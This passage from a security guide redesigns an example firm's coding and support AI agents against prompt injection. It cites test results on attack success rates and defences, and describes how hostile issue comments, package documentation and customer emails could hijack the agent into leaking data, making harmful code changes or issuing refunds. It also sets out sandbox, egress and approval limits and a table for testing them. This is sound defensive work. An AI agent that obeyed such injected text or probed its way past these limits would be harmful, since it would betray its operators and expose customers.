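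For the example firm, a useful standard is whether an attacker gains more by hijacking the reader than by lying to a human employee. A customer can already falsely tell a support worker that a parcel arrived damaged. If a hijacked reader can only make the same claim about that customer's own order, the hijack adds little risk.

### Better models and human approval

The best case for relying on the model comes from recent tests. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment, none of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, and only 1.5% succeeded on Claude Fable 5. CaMeL made GPT-5.5 less useful without measurably improving its security. Zhao and colleagues found that undefended models resisted at least 92.8% of injections in web pages and local files.

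But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the GPT-5.5 result as general immunity, because they used a fixed set of attacks, and large tests with adaptive attackers have found successful attacks on every leading model. Resistance can also vary with the test. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model hardened against injection, succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo but 9.0% on tasks that change as the agent works.

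An attack's success also depends on how the malicious text reaches the model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, undefended models resisted an average of 57% of attacks in skill files, and 62% and 76% in two tests of attacks through tool servers. With ClawGuard checking each tool call, those figures rose to 87%, 90% and 94%. The checks helped most where the models were weakest, but some attacks still succeeded.

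Christodorescu and colleagues make the more basic objection that nobody can prove a model will always follow a rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists as an open question whether it is practical to build a model that provably separates instructions from data. NVIDIA's testers found recent models harder to manipulate, but wrote that someone with enough time and expertise can still subvert nearly all of them.

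A person asked to approve an action may notice that a well-formed request makes no sense. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider human approval fairly practical for an email assistant on a desktop computer. The user asked for the message, can see its recipient and text, and can review it quickly. A vigilant user could stop many attacks that a rule about recipients would miss, such as a misleading message to a colleague.

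Approval works less well for a coding agent because the user would have to approve many technical actions, and harmful code may look ordinary. The approval screen should therefore show the facts the user needs to decide, and the agent should ask rarely enough that users still read the screen.

The evidence favours external limits wherever a single successful attack could cause harm the firm can't undo. A better model reduces how often the firm has to rely on those limits. Human approval is most useful for the few decisions that depend on meaning, such as whether a refund is justified or a code change fixes the reported bug.

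### The reworked example agent

The firm divides the agent's work into programming sessions and support sessions, and moves refunds into a separate service. Each session starts with an empty context and no shared memory.

In a programming session, the agent has a shell and can propose changes to one private repository. The shell runs in a disposable container without saved keys. The container can contact only a package mirror, a server where the firm keeps reviewed package versions and their documentation. The mirror mustn't forward requests for anything it doesn't have, or an attacker could use it to send data out. The firm also removes the web-fetch tool, which runs outside the container and would bypass its network restrictions.

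A small program outside the container holds the repository token and submits the agent's changes for a colleague to review. This review provides the supervision that Meta's Rule of Two requires.

Files that other programs execute or that the agent reads as instructions become read-only. These include editor settings, hooks, the list of required packages, the build script, the agent's own settings, AGENTS.md and the setup notes. The code host also rejects changes the agent submits to these files, in case it edits them there instead of on disk. Product code and tests must stay writable for the agent to fix bugs, so the build server runs proposed tests in a container with no secrets and the same network limits.

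In a support session, the model sees messages from only one customer and has no general tools. It returns a draft reply and, if the customer wants a refund, an order number and a reason from a fixed list. The email service removes links and images from the reply and sends it only to the address on the customer's account. The refund service runs outside the model, as the wallet guard does. It checks that the order belongs to the customer, looks up the price, and asks a person to approve refunds above $100. It pays out no more than $500 in any 24 hours.

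These changes close nine of the original 15 pairs.

| Capability | Issue comments | Package documentation | Customer email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a shell command | Remains, in the container | Remains, in the container | Closed |
| Write to the repository | Remains, with review | Remains, with review | Closed |
| Fetch a web page | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Send an email | Closed | Closed | Remains, to the same customer |
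| Issue a refund | Closed | Closed | Remains, within the service's checks |

An attacker who reaches the shell through an issue comment or package documentation can still disrupt the current task, but finds no keys and has no direct way to send data out. To get further, they need a flaw in the container or the mirror. A malicious package doesn't need to hijack the agent, but it must first pass the firm's review for the mirror.

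An attack through either of the two repository pairs succeeds only if a colleague approves a harmful change to product code or tests. An attacker who writes issue comments might disguise the change as a bug fix, while one who controls package documentation might recommend an unsafe way to use the package. These are probably the most serious paths left, because an approved change can reach customers, so the firm should focus its reviewers' time on them.

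An attacker can use customer email to get a misleading reply, such as a promise the firm didn't intend to make. They can't read another customer's messages unless they have taken over that customer's mailbox. To get an undeserved refund, they need a paid order and a false reason that the service accepts. The firm can lose at most $1,000 over two days, down from $8,000.

Text can still move between the two kinds of session. If a support worker copies a customer's complaint into the issue tracker, the agent will read it as an issue comment. The customer then has the same opportunities as anyone else who writes there.

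These restrictions inconvenience both developers and customers. The agent can't search the web for an unfamiliar error message, and a developer has to add new packages. Honest customers may have to wait when refunds reach the daily limit. If developers find the restrictions too burdensome, they may start running the old agent on their own machines, so the firm needs a quick way to approve new packages and documentation.

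### Testing each limit

The tests should insert the malicious tool call directly rather than try to persuade the model to make it, because a refusal would leave the limit untested. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this, as if an attacker had already taken over the model. Some of these calls failed to achieve the attacker's goal even without a defence, for instance because the agent hadn't yet read the data. So the assessor should first check that each call can succeed by running the test on a copy of the system with the limit switched off, using only test accounts and dummy data.

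| Limit | Test | The limit holds if |
|---|---|---|
| Removed tools | Send calls to the old fetch, email and refund tools during a programming session | No request reaches the receiving systems |
| Egress | From the container, contact a server the firm controls, look up a domain it owns, and ask the mirror for a package that doesn't exist | None of the requests leaves the firm's network |
| Secrets | Put a marked dummy key in the developer's home folder and search for it from the container | The search finds nothing |
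| Read-only files | Try to edit, replace and delete each protected file, then submit a change to it | The operating system refuses the edits and the code host rejects the change |
| Repository access | Try to write to an older repository and to merge a change without approval | The code host refuses both |
| Email | Submit a reply with a different recipient and request another test customer's messages | The reply goes only to the address on the account, and the other messages stay unavailable |
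| Refunds | Claim another test customer's order, request $101, then try to exceed $500 across midnight and from two copies of the agent | The service refuses the wrong order, holds the $101 request for approval, and pays no more than $500 in total |

If a call gets through, the assessor reopens every pair that relied on that limit. For example, a leak from the container affects both shell pairs. The firm should treat any data in the container as exposed until it has fixed the leak and repeated the test.
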